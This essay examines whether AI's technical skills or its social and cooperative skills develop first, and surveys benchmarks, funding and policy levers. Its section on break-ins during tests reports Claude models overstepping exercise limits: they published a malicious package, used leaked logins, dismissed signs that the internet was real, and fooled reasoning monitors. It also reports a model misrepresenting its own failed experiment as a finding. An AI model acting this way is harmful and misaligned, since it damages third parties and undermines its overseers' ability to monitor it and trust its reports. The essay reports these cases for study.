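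Reputation systems and hardware that can verify observations have the same weakness, in that they help against deception but do little against exclusion. Dafoe and colleagues list reputation systems among the tools that may favour honesty, and also among those that help criminals cooperate. Verification hardware, another of their candidates, makes it harder to lie about a weapons site, but it could also prove that a cartel member had kept to its quota.

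A comment under *Cooperative AI* proposes surrogate goals, which are meant to make threats less destructive. The shops' AI agent might be designed to care as much about losing a worthless digital token as about losing a sailing. The ferry company could then threaten the token instead, and if negotiations broke down, the ferry would still run. This would reduce the damage from failed threats, but threats could still be profitable because the shops might still have to pay the surcharge. It would work only if the company believed that the agent really cared about the token.

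To favour the safer skills, researchers need to measure them separately. Clifton and Martin described their own work on measurement as early-stage. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* still calls for measures that distinguish good uses of a skill from bad ones. The foundation has also funded Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, to find ways of measuring coercive ability in AI. She co-wrote *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a first attempt to measure persuasion, deception and coercion separately among AI agents. In that study, failed deals largely wiped out what agents gained by coercion when they negotiated as equals.

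Even good measurements of this kind would not show whether a skill does more good than harm overall, because that depends on how often each kind of situation occurs. Suppose tests showed that a better ability to make commitments added €20 of value to an ordinary negotiation, but destroyed €60 on average when one side could threaten the other. The improvement would be worthwhile if fewer than a quarter of real negotiations allowed such threats. Researchers can estimate the €20 and the €60 in a laboratory, but to estimate that share they would have to observe how AI agents deal with one another and with people once companies and governments deploy them.

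## Which order has AI development followed so far?

The leading AI systems of late 2026 look more like Dafoe's first imagined world than his second. They solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, while teams of the same models still act before reading one another's messages. But these systems learned a great deal about people before they became good at mathematics, which isn't the order that the technical-first view recommends.

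### Technical ability in late 2026

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, with the hardest in its fourth tier. When Epoch launched that tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name, released 14 months later, scored 98 per cent. Scores this high leave little room to show further progress, so unsolved problems have become the better measure.

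Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many other results relied. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The problem is to decide whether a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

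AI has also found weaknesses in systems that experts thought were secure. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For a key with 128 bits of strength, this reduces the number of steps needed to break it from about 2^128 to 2^64, the square root of the original number. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Nobody had deployed HAWK yet, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

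AI's technical abilities are themselves uneven. Epoch AI combines benchmark results into an index, with separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

### Social skill is harder to score

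Google DeepMind has proposed a way to put technical and social ability on the same scale. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Dafoe co-wrote, divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic, such as memory, attention and reasoning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the basic ones, and they roughly match the two sides of the debate about order. Social cognition includes reading social cues such as tone of voice, working out what others believe, want and intend (theory of mind), cooperating, negotiating, deceiving and persuading.

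Testers would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of those people it outperformed. If a system beat 95 per cent of people at problem solving and 40 per cent at social cognition, its technical ability would be ahead of its social skill. Raw scores don't allow this comparison, because 98 per cent on a mathematics test and 60 per cent on an empathy test have no common unit.

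Burnell and colleagues illustrate this method with three invented profiles and have not used it to score any real system. They write that the available tests of social cognition have large gaps. DeepMind has started a public contest to build the missing tests, announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026).

In the classic test of theory of mind, Anna puts a letter in a drawer and leaves the room, Ben moves it to a shelf, and a child must say where Anna will look when she comes back. A child who says "in the drawer" has understood that Anna's belief is now false. But a language model may have read so many versions of the story that it can give the right answer from memory. Burnell and colleagues therefore want private test questions that no model has seen.

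A single score for social cognition could also hide the differences that matter most for the order of skills. Suppose one system beats 99 per cent of people at persuasion, 90 per cent at deception, 59 per cent at negotiation and 20 per cent at cooperation, while another beats 67 per cent at all four. Both average 67, but the first would be much more worrying.

In experiments, AI out-persuaded elite debaters, but its lead over amateur mediators was modest, and teams of AIs often performed worse than a single coordinator. The evidence that technical ability is ahead of cooperative skill is therefore better than the evidence that it is ahead of social skill as a whole. Even the evidence on cooperation is thin, because the experiments on AI teams had no human teams for comparison.

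### Why mathematics pulled ahead

One likely reason is that computers can check proofs and programs automatically. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Suppose a model attempts eight proofs of a theorem and one is correct. A proof checker identifies it in seconds, training strengthens the reasoning that led to it, and next time perhaps two of the eight are correct. Developers can repeat this millions of times without needing people to judge the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

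It is hard to train a model to advise two quarrelling neighbours, because human ratings of the advice are unreliable and its results take a long time to appear. Suppose a human rater picks the better of two pieces of advice 60 per cent of the time. If raters make their mistakes independently, a majority vote needs about 65 of them to be right 95 per cent of the time. If they all prefer flattery, adding more raters won't help, and the model will learn to flatter. The real test is whether the neighbours are still on speaking terms a year later, which is far too late to guide most training.

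Computers can score some social tasks, however. In a simulated negotiation, software can count the points each side gained, so developers could train a model on millions of negotiations. But the other negotiators would usually be copies of the model, and the Overcooked experiment suggests that practicing with copies of itself prepares a model poorly for working with people.

Persuasion is also fairly easy to score. A developer can ask people for their opinion before and after a conversation, or count sales or donations. If the skills that are easiest to score improve fastest, persuasion may keep improving faster than the ability to find lasting agreements. Neither side in the debate would want that order, because AI would gain the social skill that the technical-first camp fears without much of the cooperative skill that Dafoe hopes for.

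Demand is probably another cause, alongside automatic marking. Developers' own engineers can use a better programming model as soon as it is ready, and many companies will pay for one. Demand and ease of marking have favoured the same skills, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

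Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it gave models some of its staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements for a human employee. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on those that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

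A second round of tests in November covered six models, including newer versions of both leaders. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

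None of this work was mainly social, and a system could be good at planning experiments but bad at settling disputes, or the reverse. The results are relevant to social skill only because the two kinds of work are hard to grade for similar reasons.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that people wrongly assume AI is improving slowly at the tasks it is worse at. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify, and he includes social judgement among the skills that will catch up. He cites a test in which models and human experts score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, the models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. He also cites a set of realistic legal tasks, of which GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16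 per cent in November.

That is a gain of about two percentage points a month. At that rate, reaching 100 per cent would take another three and a half years, but this is only a rough guide because progress on such tests is rarely constant. Todd explains the progress by saying that tasks vary in how easily they can be checked. The usual training methods still work on tasks that are harder to check, but they take longer, and what a model learns from checkable tasks partly carries over to them.

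The chasm between AI's scores on verifiable and open-ended tasks can grow even if its open-ended skills are only a short time behind. Suppose that in one year AI's score rises from 40 to 95 on verifiable tasks and from 10 to 40 on open-ended ones. The gap has grown from 30 points to 55, but AI now does as well on open-ended tasks as it did on verifiable ones a year earlier, so the delay is only a year. Kapoor and colleagues' description fits the gap in scores, and Todd's fits the delay.

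The delay matters more to the debate about order than the gap in points, because it determines how long technical ability stays ahead of cooperative skill. Todd's forecast amounts to a version of the by-product view in which cooperative skill arrives about two years late. Epoch's results give it mixed support. If the October and November scores are comparable, Anthropic's best model improved from 65 to 82 per cent between versions, while OpenAI's didn't improve. Todd's examples from philosophy, law and finance are weak evidence about bargaining between people who distrust each other.

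### People first, mathematics second

Language models picked up a good deal of ordinary social understanding while they were still poor at mathematics, although their current profile looks technical-first. They did so because developers first train a model to predict text, and some idea of what people want helps it predict the next line of a novel, a court transcript or an online quarrel. The Habermas Machine, which used Chinchilla, a model from 2022, slightly outperformed amateur mediators. In 2025, the best models could still solve only about one in twenty of the FrontierMath problems, though they can now solve almost all of them.

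The leading models are very different from Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie and Hubinger's STEM AI, which were meant to master science without knowing what people are like. They may be closer to the AI Kumar and Garrabrant warned against, which has a mediocre model of humans. They also don't fit Dafoe's plan, because developers have put much of their effort into mathematics and software rather than cooperation.

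So neither plan has had a real trial, and the record can't show which would have been safer, but it can provide evidence about their assumptions. Two episodes from 2026 are especially relevant, one to the claim that socially simple AI is easier to manage and the other to the claim that technical advances will outpace people's ability to adapt.

### Break-ins during tests

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Each exercise gave the model a fictional target and a hidden piece of information to retrieve. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

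The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Once online, it tried to buy a phone number so that it could sign up for an email address, but it had no way to pay, so it used a free throwaway email service instead. It used that address to open an account at the public repository from which programmers install most Python software, then uploaded a malicious package, which 15 systems installed. One of those systems leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

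Anthropic identified two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness. They dismissed or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to complete the task. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the exercise. These findings don't cover a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

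Mythos 5 needed very little social skill to do this damage. It had to know that somebody would install the package, but it didn't have to win anyone's trust in conversation. This weakens the case for expecting an AI to be safe because it is good at programming and bad with people. MIRI never expected such an AI to be safe, since programming comes first on its list of dangerous subjects. The incidents provide little evidence for or against MIRI's narrower version of the technical-first idea, because an AI that knew only medicine could not have carried out the attack.

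A better understanding of people might have prevented some of the harm. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, partly because the real company and the fictional target shared a name. When researchers reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. It had to understand what permission is to respond to those clues. Mythos 5, by contrast, mostly carried on when researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its main problem seems to have been its dispositions rather than its understanding.

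Other findings support the technical-first camp's concern about reviewers. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when it was told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic also tested AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning convinced them that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in July, when *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the first three cases as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. The company later said that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote.

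The incidents can't show which order is safer. All the models had learned from human text, so there was no socially simple model to compare them with. They were also running without their usual safeguards and had instructions to attack something. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning that the first three cases were isolated and not a controlled comparison.

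Later tests suggest that technically skilled models need not be reckless. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. However, the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on the real internet.

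### A restricted release and rushed repairs

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because its hacking ability had increased sharply. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. This was differential development on a small scale, since defenders got the tool before most attackers could. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The defenders' head start lasted about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

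Linford (2026) writes in *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* that bank executives and the US National Security Agency privately told Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had caused recent outages. AIs other than Mythos also find such flaws. Linford mentions a critical 12-year-old flaw in Java that another company's AI discovered.

Outages like these can follow from sensible decisions. Suppose a bank needs two weeks to test a fix. If it waits, there is a 1 per cent chance of a break-in that would cost €5 million, an expected loss of €50,000. If it installs the fix untested, there is a 4 per cent chance of an outage that would cost €2 million, an expected loss of €80,000, so the bank should wait. But if AI makes attacks easier and the chance of a break-in rises to 3 per cent, the expected loss from waiting rises to €150,000, and the bank should install the fix untested.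 If it installs 100 such fixes untested, it can expect about four outages.

Cooperation could let banks install software fixes quickly without skipping tests. Ten banks that use the same software could each test a tenth of the fixes and share the results. But banks compete, so they might hesitate to reveal their weaknesses or depend on a rival's tests. An AI mediator might help them agree, but so might a regulator or an industry association. Faster automated testing, which is a technical ability, might make the agreement unnecessary.

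The episode supports Dafoe's claim that technical advances can strain institutions, but gives much less support to his remedy. People set up Project Glasswing without waiting for AI to become a better negotiator. Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to improve quickly, and they propose reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which doesn't require AI skills to develop in any particular order.

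Project Glasswing was also easier to arrange because one company could decide alone to hold back its model. If two rivals had reached the same level in the same week, each might have released its model for fear that the other would do so first. They would have needed a way to enforce any agreement to wait, and would have had only days to find one.

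## Can anyone change the order?

The order of skills is worth arguing about only if someone can change it, and there is a serious case that no one can. Companies build what customers will pay for, armies adopt what helps them win, and anyone who holds back falls behind. On this view, AI became good at mathematics and software first because those skills were easy to train and profitable to sell, and no foundation or parliament could have made mediation come first.

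### What competition leaves open

Dafoe wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, a family of theories in which technology develops largely by its own logic and societies have to adapt. He told 80,000 Hours that scholars who study a single invention closely usually find people making choices, while those who study whole centuries find trends that nobody seems to steer. He thinks both can be right at their own scale, and that military and economic competition connects the two. A society can ignore a new technology for a while, but if a rival gains an advantage from it, the society must adopt it or lose resources to the rival.

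His main example is Japan. On Dafoe's account, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. This lasted about 200 years. In 1853, Commodore Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannons and promised to return with more ships. After 15 years of upheaval, Japan had a new government determined to industrialise. Japan had been free to choose only while stronger powers left it alone, and Wiblin pointed out that it owed much of that time to being surrounded by sea.

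An AI company that kept its models ignorant of people could lose its market within months to rivals whose models understood customers. Competition therefore works against the technical-first view. It is more favorable to the cooperation-first view, because an agent that can make good deals is useful to its owner, but to that extent companies will build such agents anyway. Deliberate effort probably achieves most on work that competition neither discourages nor rewards. AI for checking arms treaties may be one example, since many countries would benefit but few would pay for it.

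Competition also has less influence over when an invention arrives than over whether it does. Dafoe noted that some of the ideas behind neural networks came long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. Once computing was cheap, so many people could experiment that somebody would soon have found the missing ideas. Effort can therefore bring an invention forward by perhaps a few years.

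Technology may have more workable paths than determinists assume. *No True Scotland*, by the blogger criticalmaas, collects cases of premodern societies whose technologies diverged in surprising ways, although the author also asks how relevant they are to the modern era.

Dafoe himself has doubts about steering technology. Someone would have to know of two workable paths and predict which would turn out better. Anyone who knew even one workable next step could build a business on it, so people should rarely know two. Predicting the consequences is harder still, because each path leads to further inventions. Dafoe nevertheless supports early work on both safety and cooperation, because he thinks it is likely to be beneficial on average.

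### Benchmarks and contests

The easiest way to influence the order is to publish a benchmark for a neglected skill, which almost any research group can do. Dafoe said that a good benchmark gives researchers a target, and that the Cooperative AI Foundation had found benchmarks to be an effective use of its money.

The foundation's largest attempt was the Concordia contest in 2024, which it ran with Google DeepMind and several universities. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five kinds of story, each with a language model as game master. In one, workers decided each day whether to strike or go to work, and the boss would raise wages only if enough of them struck. In another, the elders of two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders and had to keep the support of their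 own villagers.

Every contestant had to use the same small language model, Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters. They competed by writing code around it, such as a memory or a routine for weighing offers, so a team could not win by paying for a better model. They practised on public scenarios, but the final evaluation used 14 new ones with unfamiliar partners. Sometimes copies of a contestant's agent made up most of the group, which tested whether they could keep cooperating when a few players were selfish. At other times the agent was in the minority and had to adapt to other players' customs.

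The average score was about 0.43, where 0 is the worst possible result in each scenario and 1 is the best. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* reports that 15 of the 25 final entries beat its best ready-made agent. In Smith and colleagues' statistical analysis, only five were significantly better than a standard "rational" agent. Several contestants also said their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, so they may have tuned the agents to those scenarios without making them more cooperative in general.

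The contest attracted 197 participants, but it offers no evidence that a benchmark can change the order in which AI skills develop, because that would require large developers to train their models for it. Even if they did, it would be hard to tell whether the benchmark caused any improvement. For example, scores on the hardest FrontierMath problems rose from about 5 to 98 per cent in 14 months, but developers had strong reasons to improve their models' mathematics even without the benchmark.

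Contests can also reward the wrong behaviour. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld imagines a tournament in which a player can secretly take 100 points from an opponent without gaining or losing any itself. A player who cared only about its own points would have no reason to do this. But if the prize goes to the top-ranked player, lowering a rival's score helps as much as raising one's own. Oesterheld suggests dividing the players into two groups, having each player compete only against the other group, and ranking it only within its own. Nobody then gains by hurting an opponent, but each player meets about half as many opponents, so the ranking is less reliable.

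### Grants, prizes and promises to buy

Researchers can ignore a benchmark. Foundations, companies and governments can also pay them directly to work on cooperative AI, but the sums have been small. According to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*, the Cooperative AI Foundation spent £1.73 million that year and had six employees on average. One donor, Macroscopic Ventures, provided $3.0 million, nearly all of the charity's income for the year, as part of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million.

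There was a shortage of strong projects as well as money. The foundation received just over 350 applications to its main grant programme and funded three, although it ended the year with £2.7 million in reserve. It also judged only 30 per cent of the applications for its PhD fellowships to be both relevant and of high quality. A much larger budget might therefore have achieved little at first.

Larger sums have followed. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a joint call for proposals worth up to $10 million, with partners including the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The AI industry also has its own safety fund, worth over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a University of Toronto project on how penalties regulate groups of AI agents, but most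 of the other projects listed are about cyberattacks and similar dangers.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates in *Preparing for Launch* that all technical research on AI misuse and misalignment receives roughly $100 million a year. The Cooperative AI Foundation spent about 2 per cent of that in 2024. Spending on AI infrastructure is far larger. The International Energy Agency expects $4 trillion of investment related to data centres by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Spread over five years, this would be $800 billion a year, or 80,000 times the joint call.

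The comparison is crude, because data centres do much besides training frontier models, and AI companies also pay their own engineers to make agents work together. But it shows that funders can't change the order by outspending the industry, so they have to find work that the industry neglects. The Cooperative AI Foundation makes this argument for the joint call in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026). The foundation expects markets to solve some of the problems that arise when agents with different owners interact, and wants to pay for research on the rest.

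It is still unknown whether the grants have changed anything. The Cooperative AI Foundation says in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that many of the projects it funded have not finished and that it is too early to judge their long-term effects.

Forethought also suggests that governments offer prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if somebody develops it. Suppose an AI system that monitors ceasefires would cost €40 million to develop but could earn only €15 million from private customers. No company would build it, even if it were worth €200 million to the public. If governments promised another €30 million for a system that passed an agreed test, a company that was sure of passing would profit by €5 million.

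A company that put its chances of success at 60 per cent would expect to earn only €27 million, so it still wouldn't try unless the promise rose to about €52 million. A grant avoids this extra cost because it is paid in advance, but the public loses its money if the project fails.

Promises to buy also depend on a test that the buyer can write in advance. Governments could test a ceasefire monitor on staged violations. A good test for an AI mediator is much harder to write, because the parties may not know for years whether their agreement will hold. Promises to buy therefore work better for the technical tools for cooperation than for bargaining skill.

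The Institute for Progress cites Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, as an example of successful acceleration. The government combined financial incentives with faster regulation, and a vaccine was ready in nine months, more than ten times faster than usual. The programme shows that a determined government can speed up a technology when it knows exactly what it wants, but nobody has an equally clear specification for a cooperative AI.

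### When governments build it themselves

A government can also develop an ability directly. In the 1980s, the United States decided to support public tools for reading genes through the Human Genome Project. According to the Institute for Progress, the results became a common resource and helped prevent companies from taking out broad patents on raw genetic sequences.

America's current project of this kind favours technical ability. It is the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up science with AI. The potential gain in speed is large. CSIS's *The Genesis Mission* mentions a robot that carried out 688 experiments in eight days, more than a typical PhD student would run in four years. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a system combining biological datasets, frontier-scale models and automated laboratories could greatly accelerate discovery, but might also make it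 easier to cause harm.

Ordinary frontier models have already learned about people, so adding a laboratory increases their technical ability without reducing their social understanding. This differs from the technical-first plan that MIRI or Hubinger described.

Forethought suggests that an international project could instead build AI for negotiation, forecasting and policy advice. International control would matter more for an AI mediator than for a laboratory. Scientists in any country can check a new material for themselves, but a government that received a mediator from its rival would have to worry about hidden backdoors. If the two governments built it together, each could inspect it from the start, but they would first have to agree to cooperate.

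Governments could also change what AI learns by releasing data. The Institute for Progress says that much of the world's useful scientific data sits on hard drives in government agencies and universities, and that better policy could make it available for training. The same approach might work for cooperation. Courts and labour-relations agencies have records of thousands of mediated disputes, including some whose settlements later collapsed. If the parties consented and their names were removed, a model could learn from these records which agreements last, but it could also learn how to wear down a reluctant party.

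Starting early isn't always wise. The Institute for Progress gives the example of proving mathematically that critical infrastructure software is secure. This would have been extremely expensive when the institute wrote, but better AI could suddenly make it affordable. The institute therefore recommends starting with the slow parts, such as government purchasing rules, and doing the technical work once it becomes cheap. Similarly, if general models will soon be good mediators anyway, governments would do better to work out when a court may enforce an AI's decision than to pay for a specialized AI mediator now.

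The institute's essay is mostly about developing defensive and scientific technologies sooner. It argues that the order in which people develop AI abilities can matter as much as which ones they develop. It does not rank social skill against technical ability, so a reader could accept the whole argument and still hold any of the three views.

### Limits on chosen capabilities

The remaining way to change the order is to delay some capabilities. Most proposals for an international AI project would give it control of all large training runs. Forethought prefers a narrower monopoly, covering only runs that exceed a threshold of computing power and aim at particular abilities. These are mainly automating AI research, designing chips, and developing potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could build other large models, either by getting permission in advance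 or under a law that prohibits only the restricted kind. Forethought considers the second option less restrictive but riskier.

Forethought thinks this could work because only a handful of companies can afford such large runs. Inspectors could work inside these companies and test the models at regular intervals during training. The companies would also have less reason to cheat because they could still make large profits from permitted models. Combining this policy with subsidies for negotiating tools would clearly favour cooperation-first, because it would restrain a technical ability while advancing a social one.

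However, the ability that Forethought most wants to restrain is now part of ordinary products. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at the biggest AI companies, though four years earlier it could barely write a coherent line. A model that can do this is already helping with AI research. Regulators could still forbid further improvement, but they would struggle to separate gains in programming from gains in AI research. Forethought compares its rule to the law on financial fraud, which works without a precise list of fraudulent acts. It also admits that outsiders might retrain a permitted model to do forbidden things.

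Two American proposals from the autumn of 2026 also single out certain abilities. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with one of several "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal AI department. The bill has not become law. Reason describes it in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

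A list of forbidden traits can favour one order over another, since forbidding AI that improves other AI would restrain a technical ability, and forbidding AI that manipulates people would restrain a social one. But the bill would ban whole systems, and today's leading models have both kinds of skill in a single network. If a model's programming ability made it illegal, the public would lose its mediating ability too. The general pause would also stop progress in both. While it lasted, the order would depend mostly on which smaller systems remained legal. AlphaFold and other narrow scientific tools might stay legal more easily than a good mediator, which needs broad knowledge of people and the world. The bill could therefore put technical ability somewhat ahead, though its sponsors were trying to prevent superintelligence.

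In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress. It would affect technical ability more directly, but it would probably slow progress in social skill too, because automated AI research could speed up progress in every skill.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a delay instead of a ban. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei would also require outside testing and let the government block risky training, but he opposes a general pause. Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control.

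If a company produced a much stronger model every 180 days, a 75-day wait would lengthen each cycle to 255 days, and the company would complete about four cycles in three years instead of six. The real effect should be smaller, because the previous model could keep helping during the wait. Either way, mathematics, persuasion and negotiation would all arrive later, in much the same order. The wait would give an advantage only to work that doesn't depend on the newest models, such as drafting inspection rules or training judges to assess AI evidence. This could leave people better prepared for technical advances without making AI better at cooperation.

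The government's power to block training is the part of Amodei's plan that could change the order, if officials used it selectively. They might block a run meant to improve hacking and approve one meant to improve mediation. But most large runs aim to improve many abilities at once.

Any delay also has a downside. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate by Jacob Trefethen, who works on global health funding, that a set of achievable medical technologies, including new vaccines against malaria and tuberculosis, could save about 3.6 million lives a year. If all of them arrived 75 days late, about 740,000 more people would die. A 75-day pause in AI research would probably delay them by much less, since vaccines also need clinical trials and factories. But a policy that held back scientific AI for years could do harm on this scale.

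There is some precedent for restricting a dangerous technology. The United States classified research on nuclear fission in 1942, and the Institute for Progress notes that nuclear weapons have since spread more slowly than most experts expected. However, inspectors can look for uranium and the plants that process it. They can also count AI chips, but a chip can train a model for mathematics as easily as one for persuasion. Limits on computing power are therefore easier to enforce than limits on particular skills, but they do less to change the order.

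### When the push spreads

Efforts to advance one skill may also advance others. In the Concordia contest, persuasion was the main ability that separated the best agents from the standard one. The score depended on how much of the group cooperated, so an agent that talked reluctant workers into a strike earned more points. If a large developer trained a model on millions of such games, the model might become a better organiser, but probably also a better canvasser for any cause.

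Designers could reduce this problem by adding games in which the other players are right to refuse. For example, a worker with a sick child and no savings might refuse to join a strike that would ruin her even if it succeeded. The agent would lose points for talking her into it and gain points for finding an arrangement that protected her, such as a strike fund. It would still learn how to persuade people, but it would also practise recognising when it shouldn't.

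Progress can also spread between social and technical skills, since what a model learns in one field often helps it in others. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a destabilising weapon will arrive in six years and the AI that can check for it in eight. A programme brings the checking AI forward by *a* years, and a share *s* of that speed-up carries over to the weapon. The gap then shrinks by

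*a*(1 − *s*)

years. If *a* is two and nothing carries over, the gap closes completely. If half carries over, the weapon arrives in five years and the checking AI in six, so the world still spends a year exposed. If 90 per cent carries over, the gap shrinks by only about ten weeks, while the weapon arrives almost two years sooner.

The value of *s* probably varies widely between methods. It should be high for a programme that makes general models cleverer in the hope that they will negotiate better. It should also be high for scientific projects that use general models, which could improve social skill as well. The filtering experiments on dangerous biology suggest that *s* can be low for a narrow subject, but cooperation draws on much more of what a model knows.

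It should be lowest for work that doesn't involve training a model, such as designing the contracts and mediators that got self-interested agents to cooperate in Tewolde and colleagues' games. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* is about such arrangements. A standard contract that two companies' agents could both sign would help the agents cooperate without teaching either one about persuasion.
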